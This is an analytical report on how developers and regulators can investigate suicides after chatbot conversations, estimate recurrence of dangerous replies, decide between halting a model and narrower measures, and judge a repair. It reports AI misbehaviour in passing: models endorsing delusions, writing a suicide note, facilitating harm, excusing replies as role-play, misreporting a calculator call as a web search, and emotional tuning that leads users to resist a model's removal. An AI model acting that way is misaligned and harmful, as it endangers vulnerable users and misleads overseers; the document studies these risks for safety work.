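Stored memory is harder to restore. A chatbot with memory can carry details from one conversation into the next, so the log of a person's last chat may omit some of what shaped the replies. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) warns that memory can sustain delusions across conversations and deepen dependence. Neither Moore and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues tested these effects.

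A replay will also tend to look better than the original even if nobody has repaired anything. Moore and colleagues found delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, in 86.2% of the original replies they graded. When they reran the conversations with GPT-4o, which had produced most of the originals, they found it in 50.3%. Missing memory and system prompts may explain part of the gap. Selection explains another part, because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly, and some had gone badly by chance. Investigators pick a log because someone died, so they should expect a similar drop, and the company should not cite it as proof of a repair.

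Even OpenAI, with access to its own systems, has trouble reproducing live conditions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations from earlier models to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies it would use a browser tool as a calculator but present this as a web search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high, mainly because the replay differed from the live service.

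### Would it have happened anyway?

Engineers can rerun the model, but they can't observe what would have happened to the user without it. Laura Reiley, Rottenberg's mother, believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have revealed more to the people around her and "might be alive today". This is plausible, since Rottenberg was telling ChatGPT things that she kept from her therapist. But she was depressed and deeply ashamed of it, so she might have hidden her thoughts from everyone even without the chatbot, and the log is consistent with both explanations.

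Drug assessors face the same difficulty, and their causality scales would rate many such deaths as no more than "possible". A court may need stronger evidence of causation before it awards damages. But a developer can decide that a model has a dangerous fault without knowing whether the fault changed the outcome for one person. If ChatGPT will write a suicide note for someone who asks three times, that is a fault whether or not the note affected what happened to Rottenberg.

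The size of the risk still depends on how often dangerous replies change what people do, which investigators cannot determine from a single log. If such replies rarely change behavior, a fault that produces thousands of them may cause few deaths.

### Two thousand deaths a week

It is tempting to count the users who have died and ask whether the number is high. For suicide, this hardly works. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the World Health Organization's estimate of 727,000 suicides in 2021, or 8.9 per 100,000 people after adjusting for age. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. If they die by suicide at about the world rate:

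1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year, or about 2,080 a week.

Those deaths would happen even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests there may be more than 20 suicide attempts for each adult who dies by suicide, so there could also be more than 40,000 attempts a week.

The true figure for ChatGPT's users could be higher or lower, because they are not a random sample of humanity and people in distress may be especially likely to talk to a chatbot. Even the estimate of the worldwide suicide total has a margin of error of about 7% in either direction. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 5%, there would be more than 5,000 extra deaths a year, but this calculation could not detect them or any lives that the chatbot saved.

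The few dozen deaths that have reached the courts or the news are a tiny fraction of 108,000. The product could be harmless, with some users dying from other causes, or it could be dangerous, with its role almost always going unnoticed. Natalizumab was different because patients like those taking it almost never developed the brain infection without the drug.

Investigators can make each case more informative, as in the natalizumab situation, by defining the event more narrowly. Suicide among users has a huge background rate, but a suicide soon after the model helped to plan it should almost never happen with a safe model. The evidence is therefore in the content of the conversations.

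Suicidal conversations are common. The figures in the table are the shares OpenAI published in October 2025 multiplied by 1.2 billion users, assuming those shares have not changed.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week, out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
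| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can alter the figures considerably, and that its detection system produces false positives. The groups also overlap. In August 2026, NPR still used the 0.15% figure for suicidal conversations, applying it to an older count of 900 million users to estimate 1.35 million people a week.

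Even if all 2,080 expected deaths were among the 1.8 million people in the first row, only about one in 870 of those people would die in a given week. Suicidal messages in the log of a user who died are therefore weak evidence about the model. The model's replies matter, and so does whether they were worse than its replies to similar users who survived. A developer could make that comparison with its own records.

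The public figures are not enough to determine how many suicidal users get a bad reply. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The company deliberately chose difficult cases, so it would be wrong to apply the 9% failure rate to 1.8 million people. It also estimated that unsatisfactory replies in real use had fallen by 65%, but did not publish the earlier rate.

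### What one event says about the next

Suppose investigators have confirmed one death that followed a dangerous reply, six months after the model's launch. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, is a standard way to estimate how often such events will recur. If the expected number in a period is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* events is *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) ÷ *k*!.

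With one observed event, the 95% interval for *m* runs from 0.025 to 5.6. If *m* were 0.025, the chance of seeing any event would be only 2.5%, and if it were 5.6, the chance of seeing one or none would also be 2.5%. If use stays the same, the data therefore fit anything from one death every 20 years to almost one a month.

Engineers usually know more than the count, and Bayes' theorem lets them combine it with what they believed beforehand. Suppose there are two possibilities:

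- The fault is isolated. It needs such unusual conditions that only 0.05 reported events would be expected by now.
- The fault is systematic. It affects a common kind of conversation, and two reported events would be expected by now.

Before the death, the engineers thought there was a 10% chance that the model had the systematic fault. The chance of exactly one event is 27.1% if the fault is systematic (2 × e^−2) and 4.8% if it is isolated (0.05 × e^−0.05). Multiplying each by its prior probability gives 0.1 × 0.271 = 0.0271 for the systematic fault and 0.9 × 0.0476 = 0.0428 for the isolated one. After the death, the probability of the systematic fault is therefore 0.0271 ÷ (0.0271 + 0.0428), or about 39%.

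Two events in the same six months would have raised the probability to 96% by the same calculation. The rise is so large because an isolated fault would produce two events in only about one in 840 such periods. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash. But waiting for that much certainty would mean waiting until another person died. With the probability at 39%, the engineers should already expect about 0.8 further reported events in the next six months if they change nothing.

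The answer depends on the prior and on how many cases come to light:

| Prior chance of a systematic fault | After one event | After two events | After one event, if a tenth as many cases come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| 10% | 39% | 96% | 79% |
| 30% | 71% | 99% | 93% |

In the last column, poor reporting makes a single report more alarming, which may seem odd. With good reporting, a systematic fault would probably have produced more than one report by now, so the absence of others is reassuring. That absence means little if most cases go unreported. Suicides after chatbot use are easy to miss, so the last column is probably more realistic for them.

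Counting unrelated deaths has the opposite effect. Suppose investigators accept cases too easily, adding 0.45 expected reports whichever kind of fault the model has. One report then lowers the probability of a systematic fault from 10% to 7%, and two raise it only to 28%. About 2,000 ChatGPT users die by suicide each week, so a developer that counted every user's death would learn nothing from this calculation. Publicity can cause a similar error if news of the first death prompts other families to search old chat logs.

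The prior should come from evidence too. If replays produce a dangerous reply 1.5% of the time and slight rewordings do the same, a prior of 10% is far too low. If engineers have restored the original conditions and thousands of replays and variants produce no dangerous replies, a prior below 10% is reasonable. The two event rates are also guesses until someone measures them, so engineers should run the calculation with several values.

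### One fault, copied to everyone

Every user of a given version of a hosted model gets replies from the same weights, so a fault in the weights can't be limited to one user the way a badly fitted bolt can be limited to one plane. If one person can get a dangerous reply, so can anyone else who creates the same conditions.

Those conditions may be rare, so investigators have to find out what they were and how many people share them. Rottenberg's therapist prompt was popular on Reddit, so other people had probably given ChatGPT the same instructions. A long conversation, a particular memory setting or repeated requests after a refusal may also have been necessary. Engineers can replay the conversation with each of these removed in turn to see which ones change how often the model gives the harmful response.

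The fault may extend to other versions and other companies' models. Moore and colleagues found delusion-linked behaviour in every model they tested, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original logs and 13.2% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. The share of replies that facilitated harm ranged from zero for some versions of GPT-5.4 to 11.6% for a version of Grok 4.20. In its written reasoning, one large Qwen model, from China's Alibaba, often justified its replies by treating the exchange as fiction or role-play, which suggests a cause that could affect many conversations.

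### Forecasting rare replies from small tests

A fault that appears once in a million conversations will usually not show up in a test of 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, introduces a way to predict such faults from smaller tests. The method measures how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure, even if none occurs.

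For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model gives a particular dangerous output. They then rank the prompts and look at how that probability rises among the riskiest ones. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a dangerous reply, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in prompts:

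| Riskiest share of prompts | Exponent | Chance of a dangerous reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

The first two rows are measurements and the others are forecasts. To make the forecasts, the researchers fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts. They plot −log(−log *p*), where *p* is a prompt's probability of causing the behaviour, against the logarithm of the share of prompts that are at least as risky. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as floods, predicts a roughly straight line under fairly general conditions.

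Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The prompts asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast 90,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

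The method assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will write, and the experiments did not test what happens when they don't. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific sentence, because generating enough full replies would have cost too much.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful replies. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful reply about 95% of the time.

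They also showed that a single reply can be misleading. When given each of 313 harmful requests once, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. The experiments tested small open-weight models on single questions, so they don't show how well the technique works in long conversations. The technique also requires access to the model's weights, which the developer of a closed model has but outside investigators usually don't.

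OpenAI's replays of real traffic are more realistic. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But the company says the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a chatbot answered two billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit could produce almost 10,000 bad replies daily.

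Newer work tries to cover that range. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested a method on 12 models without using their weights, but it measured extreme use of computing resources, not harm to users.

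These methods forecast dangerous replies. To forecast deaths, a developer would also need to know how often such a reply leads someone to act, which nobody has measured. The log of a fatal conversation gives engineers a starting point that a random sample doesn't. They can generate 1,000 variants of it, measure the risk in each, and forecast the worst reply among a million similar conversations, which is about as far as Jones and colleagues extrapolated. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT may talk to more than a million suicidal users in a week.

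## Choosing between a full halt and a narrower measure

A developer could adopt a strict rule of halting a model for everyone after one severe harm, until it shows that the model is safe. For a chatbot with a billion users, that would amount to a ban. The developer could instead compare the severe harm a halt would prevent with the harm it would cause, then check whether a narrower measure does better than either halting or doing nothing. Some of the numbers in this comparison are guesses, and some people object to making it at all.

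### The case for halting after one harm

Adam Raine's father, Matthew, came close to endorsing the strict rule in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Raine, 2025). He asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or else pull GPT-4o from the market that day. No developer can guarantee that a stochastic system will never give a dangerous reply, so in practice he was asking the company to withdraw the model.

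One reason to distrust measures short of a full halt is that the company controls the evidence. About a week after their son died, the Raines opened his phone expecting to find bullying, and found the chats instead. Raine said that OpenAI does not tell parents or regulators about such cases, and that the family learned of theirs only "by chance". In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) added that the company should not be able to keep such deaths secret. If outsiders have to prove a fault before a model is halted, a company can put off the halt by being slow with its records. Under the strict rule, that delay would hurt the company, because the model would stay off until the company had made its case for turning it back on.

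The developer can also undo a halt if the model turns out to have played no part, whereas a death is permanent. Because every user gets replies from the same weights, a fault that contributed to one death may already be affecting other people's conversations.

The threat of a halt should also make companies test harder. Raine cited press reports that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google. A company that expected to lose its main product after a death would consider a few more weeks of testing a small delay by comparison.

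### Why the rule would become a ban

If a model contributes to an average of 10 severe harms a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 99.995% (1 − e^−10, by the Poisson formula). Under a rule that halts the model after one severe harm, the average would have to fall to about 0.05 a year to keep the yearly chance of a halt below 5%. With ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, that is one severe harm for every 24 billion people who use it for a year, or about three times the world's population. Cars and most effective medicines fall far short of that standard.

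If suspicion is enough to require a halt, even a harmless model would be halted. Raine quoted Sam Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. Raine presented this as a sign of the product's danger, but it also means that more than 200 deaths a day could raise suspicion, whatever the model had said.

Anthropic made the same kind of objection to the Fable 5 order, about jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can also break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors. But they suggest regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to keep these risks from deterring developers from acting.

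A trigger that is almost certain to go off also gives developers little reason to improve. If a developer cuts harm from 10 cases a year to five, its chance of a halt falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

Supporters of the strict rule can answer this by making the halt temporary. If each case brought a three-day halt, a model with 10 cases a year would be off for about 30 days, and halving the cases would halve the lost time. This is the best version of the rule, because it penalizes the developer without banning the model and rewards improvement. But three days may be too short to repair anything, and repeated outages also do harm. Supporters could also say that a product that contributes to 10 deaths a year should not be on sale, but that depends on how many deaths it prevents, which nobody knows.

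The strict rule also gives a company reasons to avoid finding or disclosing harm. A developer that had to halt its product after every confirmed case might flag fewer messages for self-harm, delete logs sooner and settle privately with families. The usual remedy is to punish concealment more heavily than the harm itself, but someone has to discover the concealment first. Cruise was punished heavily for hiding that its car had dragged a pedestrian, after California officials learned about the dragging from another agency. When a user dies after private conversations with a chatbot, the company may be the only one that knows what the log contains.

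Finally, a halt moves people to other products. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants chatbot companies to have a legal duty of care, warns that teenagers may gravitate towards chatbots with fewer safeguards. It cites the popularity of companion apps that allow romantic or sexual roleplay, but that popularity doesn't show where people go when a chatbot disappears. A regulator could reduce the problem by testing the likely substitutes for the same fault, but a single company can't make its competitors run those tests.

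### A rule for comparing the harms

To choose between a full halt and leaving the model alone, a developer or regulator can ask whether

*h* × *t* × (1 − *s*) > *W*

where:

- *h* is the number of severe harms that the fault would cause each week if nothing changed;
- *t* is the number of weeks the repair will take;
- *s* is the share of that harm that would happen anyway, because people would move to substitutes with similar faults;
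- *W* is the harm that the withdrawal itself would do, measured in the same units.

A full halt is justified when the severe harm expected during the repair, minus the harm that would still occur as users switched to substitutes, exceeds the harm done by withdrawing the model. The value of *h* comes from an estimate of recurrence, adjusted for cases that are never discovered.

Much of the dispute over the strict rule is about these four quantities. Supporters of the rule think *h* is high, or that the company can't be trusted to estimate it, and that *W* is mostly inconvenience. Opponents think *s* and *W* are larger than they look from outside the company.

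### Weighing a death against convenience

Another objection is that nobody should trade one person's death against other people's convenience, however many people that is. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended a view of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a worker is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him means interrupting a World Cup match with a huge audience. Scanlon argued that the station must free him at once, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as the worker's, and millions of small disappointments do not add up to one.

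Halting a chatbot after a death resembles interrupting the broadcast, except that the worker is a known person who is suffering now, while the halt protects unknown people who each face a tiny risk. Societies accept small risks of death for convenience, for example by letting people drive to the shops. But people accept those risks partly because they expect manufacturers to take precautions, and a company that leaves a known fault in place has stopped taking them.

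If the objection is right, the decision rule can be kept with a narrower *W*. *W* would exclude lost revenue, lost time and annoyance, no matter how many people experience them. It would still include deaths, injuries and lasting psychological damage caused by the withdrawal, because these are as serious as the harm the halt is meant to prevent. This version would lead to more halts. It still differs from the strict rule, because losing a chatbot may also put someone in danger.

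### Pregnancies after a warning about the pill

Some of the clearest measurements of the harm a safety measure can cause come from medicine. On 19 October 1995, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that contraceptive pills containing gestodene or desogestrel doubled the risk of blood clots compared with older pills. Officials advised women to finish their current course and see a doctor, but thousands stopped taking the pill.

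Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, compared the change in conceptions around that October with the change around the previous one. In the five months after the warning, conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by 9% and births by 6% to 7%. Women under 25 and poorer women accounted for most of the effect. The researchers found no similar rise in October 1996 or October 1997, so the season does not explain the increase.

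Laurance (1997), in *Health*, cited a study published by the Office for National Statistics that estimated 30,000 extra conceptions and 10,000 extra abortions after a pill scare. The study suggested that one in 20 women on the pill may have stopped taking it. The Office for National Statistics' *Conceptions in England and Wales* also links earlier scares, in 1976–77, 1983 and 1986, with rises in conceptions.

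*The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use*, by Martin, Hilton and Kerry, examined records from 100 general practices and found that overall pill prescribing barely changed because most women switched to another type. This is compatible with a rise in pregnancies. If one woman in 20 stops taking the pill without a replacement, prescribing hardly changes, but thousands of extra pregnancies can follow.

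The research behind the warning was probably right about the pills, although Del Bono and colleagues describe it as later disproved. The European Medicines Agency's *Benefits of combined hormonal contraceptives (CHCs) continue to outweigh risks* (2014) put the yearly risk at 9 to 12 clots per 10,000 women on the pills named in the warning, 5 to 7 on older pills, and about 2 among women who used neither and were not pregnant. So a warning that was probably accurate still did harm. It may even have caused some clots in women who stopped taking the pills and became pregnant. Ann Furedi, who ran a charity called the Birth Control Trust, told reporters that pregnancy carried twice the clotting risk of the suspect pills.

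These figures show that the harm depends on what people do next, so when a developer halts a chatbot, the announcement should tell users what they can use instead and where to get help in a crisis. The figures don't give a value for *W*, because nobody had withdrawn the pills and an unplanned pregnancy is not always a severe harm.

### Replika and GPT-4o

In February 2023, after Italy's order against Replika, the company removed erotic roleplay from its companion chatbot worldwide and without warning. Companions that users had treated as partners now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide prevention lines.

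*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 before the app update (0.13% of posts) to 63 afterwards (0.65%). Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. No such shift occurred at the same time in 2022, or after a different Replika update. When the researchers read 100 posts about serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly described the writer's struggles, and 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika.

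The fivefold rise starts from only four posts. People who post on Reddit about their chatbot are not typical users, and upset people are more likely to post. The study counted expressions of distress and did not establish whether anyone came to lasting harm. In late March, the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked Replika users how much they expected to mourn different losses. On a 100-point scale, users rated losing their chatbot at 64, a pet at 75 and a favourite brand at 47. Earlier research cited in the study found that some Replika users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts. If those reports are accurate, a halt would also take away something that protects people, and *W* should include that loss.

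GPT-4o is a closer comparison, because it was one model inside a general-purpose product that kept running. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around GPT-4o's removal in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user called it a "safe haven". In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English comments, a Japanese user described crying all morning.

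The posts in Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people exaggerate in public protests. But many of the users objected to losing the choice as much as to losing the model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days and later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model.

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed the protests partly to the newer model's colder personality. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Users gave reasons beyond affection, including doubts that the replacements could do what GPT-4o had done for them.

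*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest more as grief over a lost attachment than as a reasoned judgement about what the new models could do. It also repeats one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. This makes the harms of a halt harder to weigh, because the users who would suffer most from it may also be the most exposed to the fault. Their distress is a reason to take care in withdrawing the model, but it doesn't justify leaving the model in place.

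None of these studies shows that withdrawing a chatbot has killed or seriously injured anyone, but they weren't designed to detect such harm. A fair reading is that *W* is above zero, that it falls mainly on a small group of heavy users, and that notice and a good replacement reduce it.

### Five options for one model

Suppose a user has died after a dangerous reply, and engineers can reproduce the fault but need 10 weeks to repair it. If nothing changes in that time, they expect the fault to cause 0.5 severe harms a week, or five in all. To address the objection about convenience, this example counts only severe harms on both sides of the comparison.

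All of the following numbers are assumptions:

- Minors account for 30% of the expected harm, and age checks would keep out two-thirds of them.
- An added output filter would stop 60% of the harm, but it would also block some good replies to people who needed them.
- The previous version has the same fault at a fifth of the rate, though it is worse in other ways.
- When people lose access, 40% of the harm they would have suffered follows them to other chatbots.

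| Option | Harm that remains | Harm that shifts to substitutes | Harm from the measure itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Restriction for minors | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Added output filter | 2.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Rollback | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Full halt | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

By the simple rule, a full halt is better than doing nothing, because it would prevent 5 × (1 − 0.4) = 3 severe harms and cause 1. But the filter and the rollback are both better than the halt. The developer could also put the filter on the older version. If the filter caught the same share of the harm there, the total would fall to 1.2.

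The restriction for minors does little because most of the expected harm is to adults. It might still be worth adding, since many people think a company owes more protection to a child than to an adult who has chosen to use the product.

The ranking depends on the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Effect | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version has the fault at the full rate | Rollback rises to 5.5 | Output filter, 2.3 |
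| The same, and the filter stops only 30% of the harm | Filter rises to 3.8 | Full halt, 3.0 |
| No harm shifts to substitutes | Full halt falls to 1.0 | Full halt, 1.0 |
| The fault would cause 0.4 severe harms in all, not 5 | No change falls to 0.4 | No change, 0.4 |

In practice, the most important factor is whether the previous version has the same fault, which can make rollback the worst option instead of the best. Engineers can check quickly by replaying the fatal conversation on that version, and they can test the filter the same way. A developer with an earlier version without the fault, or a good filter, rarely needs a full halt. If the developer has neither, switching the model off is the best choice in this example.

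The choice also depends on the share of harm that shifts to substitutes, which is much harder to measure. The full halt beats the rollback if less than 10% of the harm would shift. A company might leave out the shifted harm because it considers itself responsible only for what its own chatbot does to people, and it would then choose the full halt. A regulator has to count the shifted harm because it must protect those people whichever product they use.

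A developer should not use uncertainty about whether a halt would shift harm elsewhere as an excuse to avoid one. It will be tempted to assume that all its users would go somewhere worse, since that assumption lets it keep selling the product.

If the only alternative to a full halt is no change, a longer repair strengthens the case for halting, which may seem backwards. Suppose a full halt causes harm of 0.4 from the sudden loss and another 0.06 for each week without the service, or 1.0 over 10 weeks. A halt prevents 0.3 severe harms a week after allowing for substitutes, so its net benefit is 0.24 a week, which makes up for the initial 0.4 in about 12 days. The developer should therefore halt for a long repair but may reasonably stay open for a very short one. With the 737 MAX, however, the long repair seems to have been a reason to keep flying.

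The replacement can be a newer model. By the time Raine testified, OpenAI already had GPT-5 in the same app, so the strict demand was fairly easy to meet in his case. Much of the harm from withdrawing GPT-4o would have been distress among people attached to it, which notice and support could have reduced. On the evidence available then, OpenAI should have withdrawn GPT-4o.

### A stop rule written in advance

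A company that starts this calculation after a death will be doing it under pressure from customers, lawyers and investors. It can settle most of the choices beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a written response plan with thresholds, named roles and fallback systems, and training for the staff who will use it. The same parts work for harm to one user. With example numbers, a stop rule could be:

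| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two reviewers from outside the product team, one of them a clinician, agree that a user's death or serious injury followed a dangerous reply |
| Decision-maker | The safety officer on duty can restrict the model or replace it at once; only an independent board can lift the measure |
| Time limit | A temporary safeguard within 24 hours and a decision among the five options within 72 |
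| Fallback model | A version that has already passed tests on long conversations with people in crisis, with servers ready to run it |
| Conditions for return | Tests and pass marks that the board approved before the incident |

The trigger keeps the best feature of the strict rule, because one case is enough and nobody has to prove that the reply caused the death. It also avoids that rule's main weakness, because a user's death does not set it off unless the model gave a dangerous reply. The rule should have a second trigger for dangerous replies that engineers find in tests or in the logs of users who survived, so that the company does not have to wait for a death before it acts.

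O'Brien and colleagues describe several ways to share decision-making authority. At Amazon, for example, customer service agents can pull a product from sale when buyers report defects. The plan should also name who decides if senior managers can't be reached. These powers make it easy to stop a model, so the company needs to train people not to use them for every alarm.

Restarting an AI model should be harder than halting it, and vaccine trials are a useful example. When a participant in a COVID-19 vaccine trial fell ill, the investigator had to tell the company, which told the FDA and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators could accept the recommendation or ask for more information. This process could be slow. AstraZeneca, for example, needed approval from regulators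 in five countries to continue one of its trials.

An independent board would also answer part of Raine's complaint about secrecy, if the company must send the board the full log as soon as reviewers open a case. The rule can impose a full halt when a company withholds evidence, so that the company is worse off hiding a death than reporting it.

If nobody has decided within the 72-hour limit, the fallback model should replace the faulty one automatically. Otherwise, an executive could keep the faulty model running just by postponing the meeting. If there is no suitable fallback, the default should be a full halt, which gives the company a strong reason to keep a tested fallback ready.

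Some customers will need separate arrangements. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, agree in advance on backups, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. People who use the chatbot for support need, among other things, a plain explanation, a way to save their conversations and a crisis line staffed by people.

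The company should write down the conditions for returning the model to service before it needs them, much as Nirav Shah urged during the Janssen pause. Without written conditions, a halt can last too long because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it, or end too early because the model earns money.

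## Deciding that a model has been fixed

After a repair, engineers usually start by rerunning the conversation that went wrong. A safe reply is some evidence about that conversation, but little evidence about the many others that could go wrong in the same way. Waymo ran into this problem after its cars drove past stopped school buses. It finished updating the cars' software in November 2025, and a year later the regulator reported that most of the incidents it had counted came after the update.

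### Five meanings of "fixed"

| Meaning | What it claims | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The original conversation no longer goes wrong | Other wording still triggers the fault |
| Rate | The whole class of failures is rarer than a stated limit | The tests may not resemble real use |
| Cause | Engineers know why the model failed and have removed the reason | There may be a second cause |
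| Backstop | Another layer, such as an output filter, catches the bad reply | The filter can miss it |
| Side effects | Nothing else got worse | The original fault may still be there |

Suppose a chatbot wrote a suicide note for a user who asked three times, and engineers add a line to the system prompt that forbids suicide notes. They replay the logged conversation 2,000 times, and the chatbot refuses every time. But when another user asks for a farewell letter from a character in a novel, the chatbot writes it, so the repair may have done little to reduce the rate of similar harms. The engineers then add a filter that blocks farewell letters as a backstop. As a side effect, the filter also stops the chatbot from helping a dying patient write to her children.

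A product doesn't need to pass all five before it returns. Regulators allowed natalizumab back with its risk unchanged because they had an estimate of how often the harm occurred and a way to watch for new cases. The 737 MAX returned only after Boeing had removed the known cause of its crashes.

The cause is usually the hardest of the five to establish for a language model, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights and there is rarely a faulty line of code for an engineer to correct. A rollback can avoid this problem by removing whatever change introduced the fault, even if nobody fully understands it. Without a good earlier version, the developer has to rely mostly on statistical evidence about the rate.

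### The rule of three

If each reply has a probability *p* of being dangerous, the chance of seeing no dangerous replies in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small *p*, *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Engineers need three million such trials to show that the rate is below one in a million.

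Doctors have used this "rule of three" since the 1980s to assess the risk of complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in clinical trials and in monitoring after a product goes on sale, where people often base safety claims on an absence of reported harm. If no failures have been observed, the naive estimate of the failure rate is zero, which doesn't help anyone decide how much risk to accept.

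A single failure doesn't make the test worthless, but it raises the limit:

| Dangerous replies seen | 95% upper limit | Trials needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 6.3 million |

Whether a failure rate of one in a million is good enough depends on how many replies the model gives. At two billion replies a day, it means 2,000 failures a day. The measured rate also depends on what counts as a failure, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions, from harmful replies only to a broad one that includes gibberish.

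The arithmetic also assumes that engineers choose the number of trials in advance and run the test once. Suppose a team tests ten patches that do nothing, and the true rate is exactly at the limit. Each patch has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). A team under pressure to relaunch will be tempted to keep patching and retesting, and may not notice the problem because this is ordinary engineering.

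*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a partial answer with a method that keeps a running upper limit on the chance of meeting a failure that testing hasn't yet found. The limit is designed to hold, with high probability, at every point in the test, so engineers can check the results as often as they like and stop when it drops below their threshold. In its simplest form, the method still requires every input to be drawn independently from the same population.

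### What testing alone cannot show

RAND Corporation researchers Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

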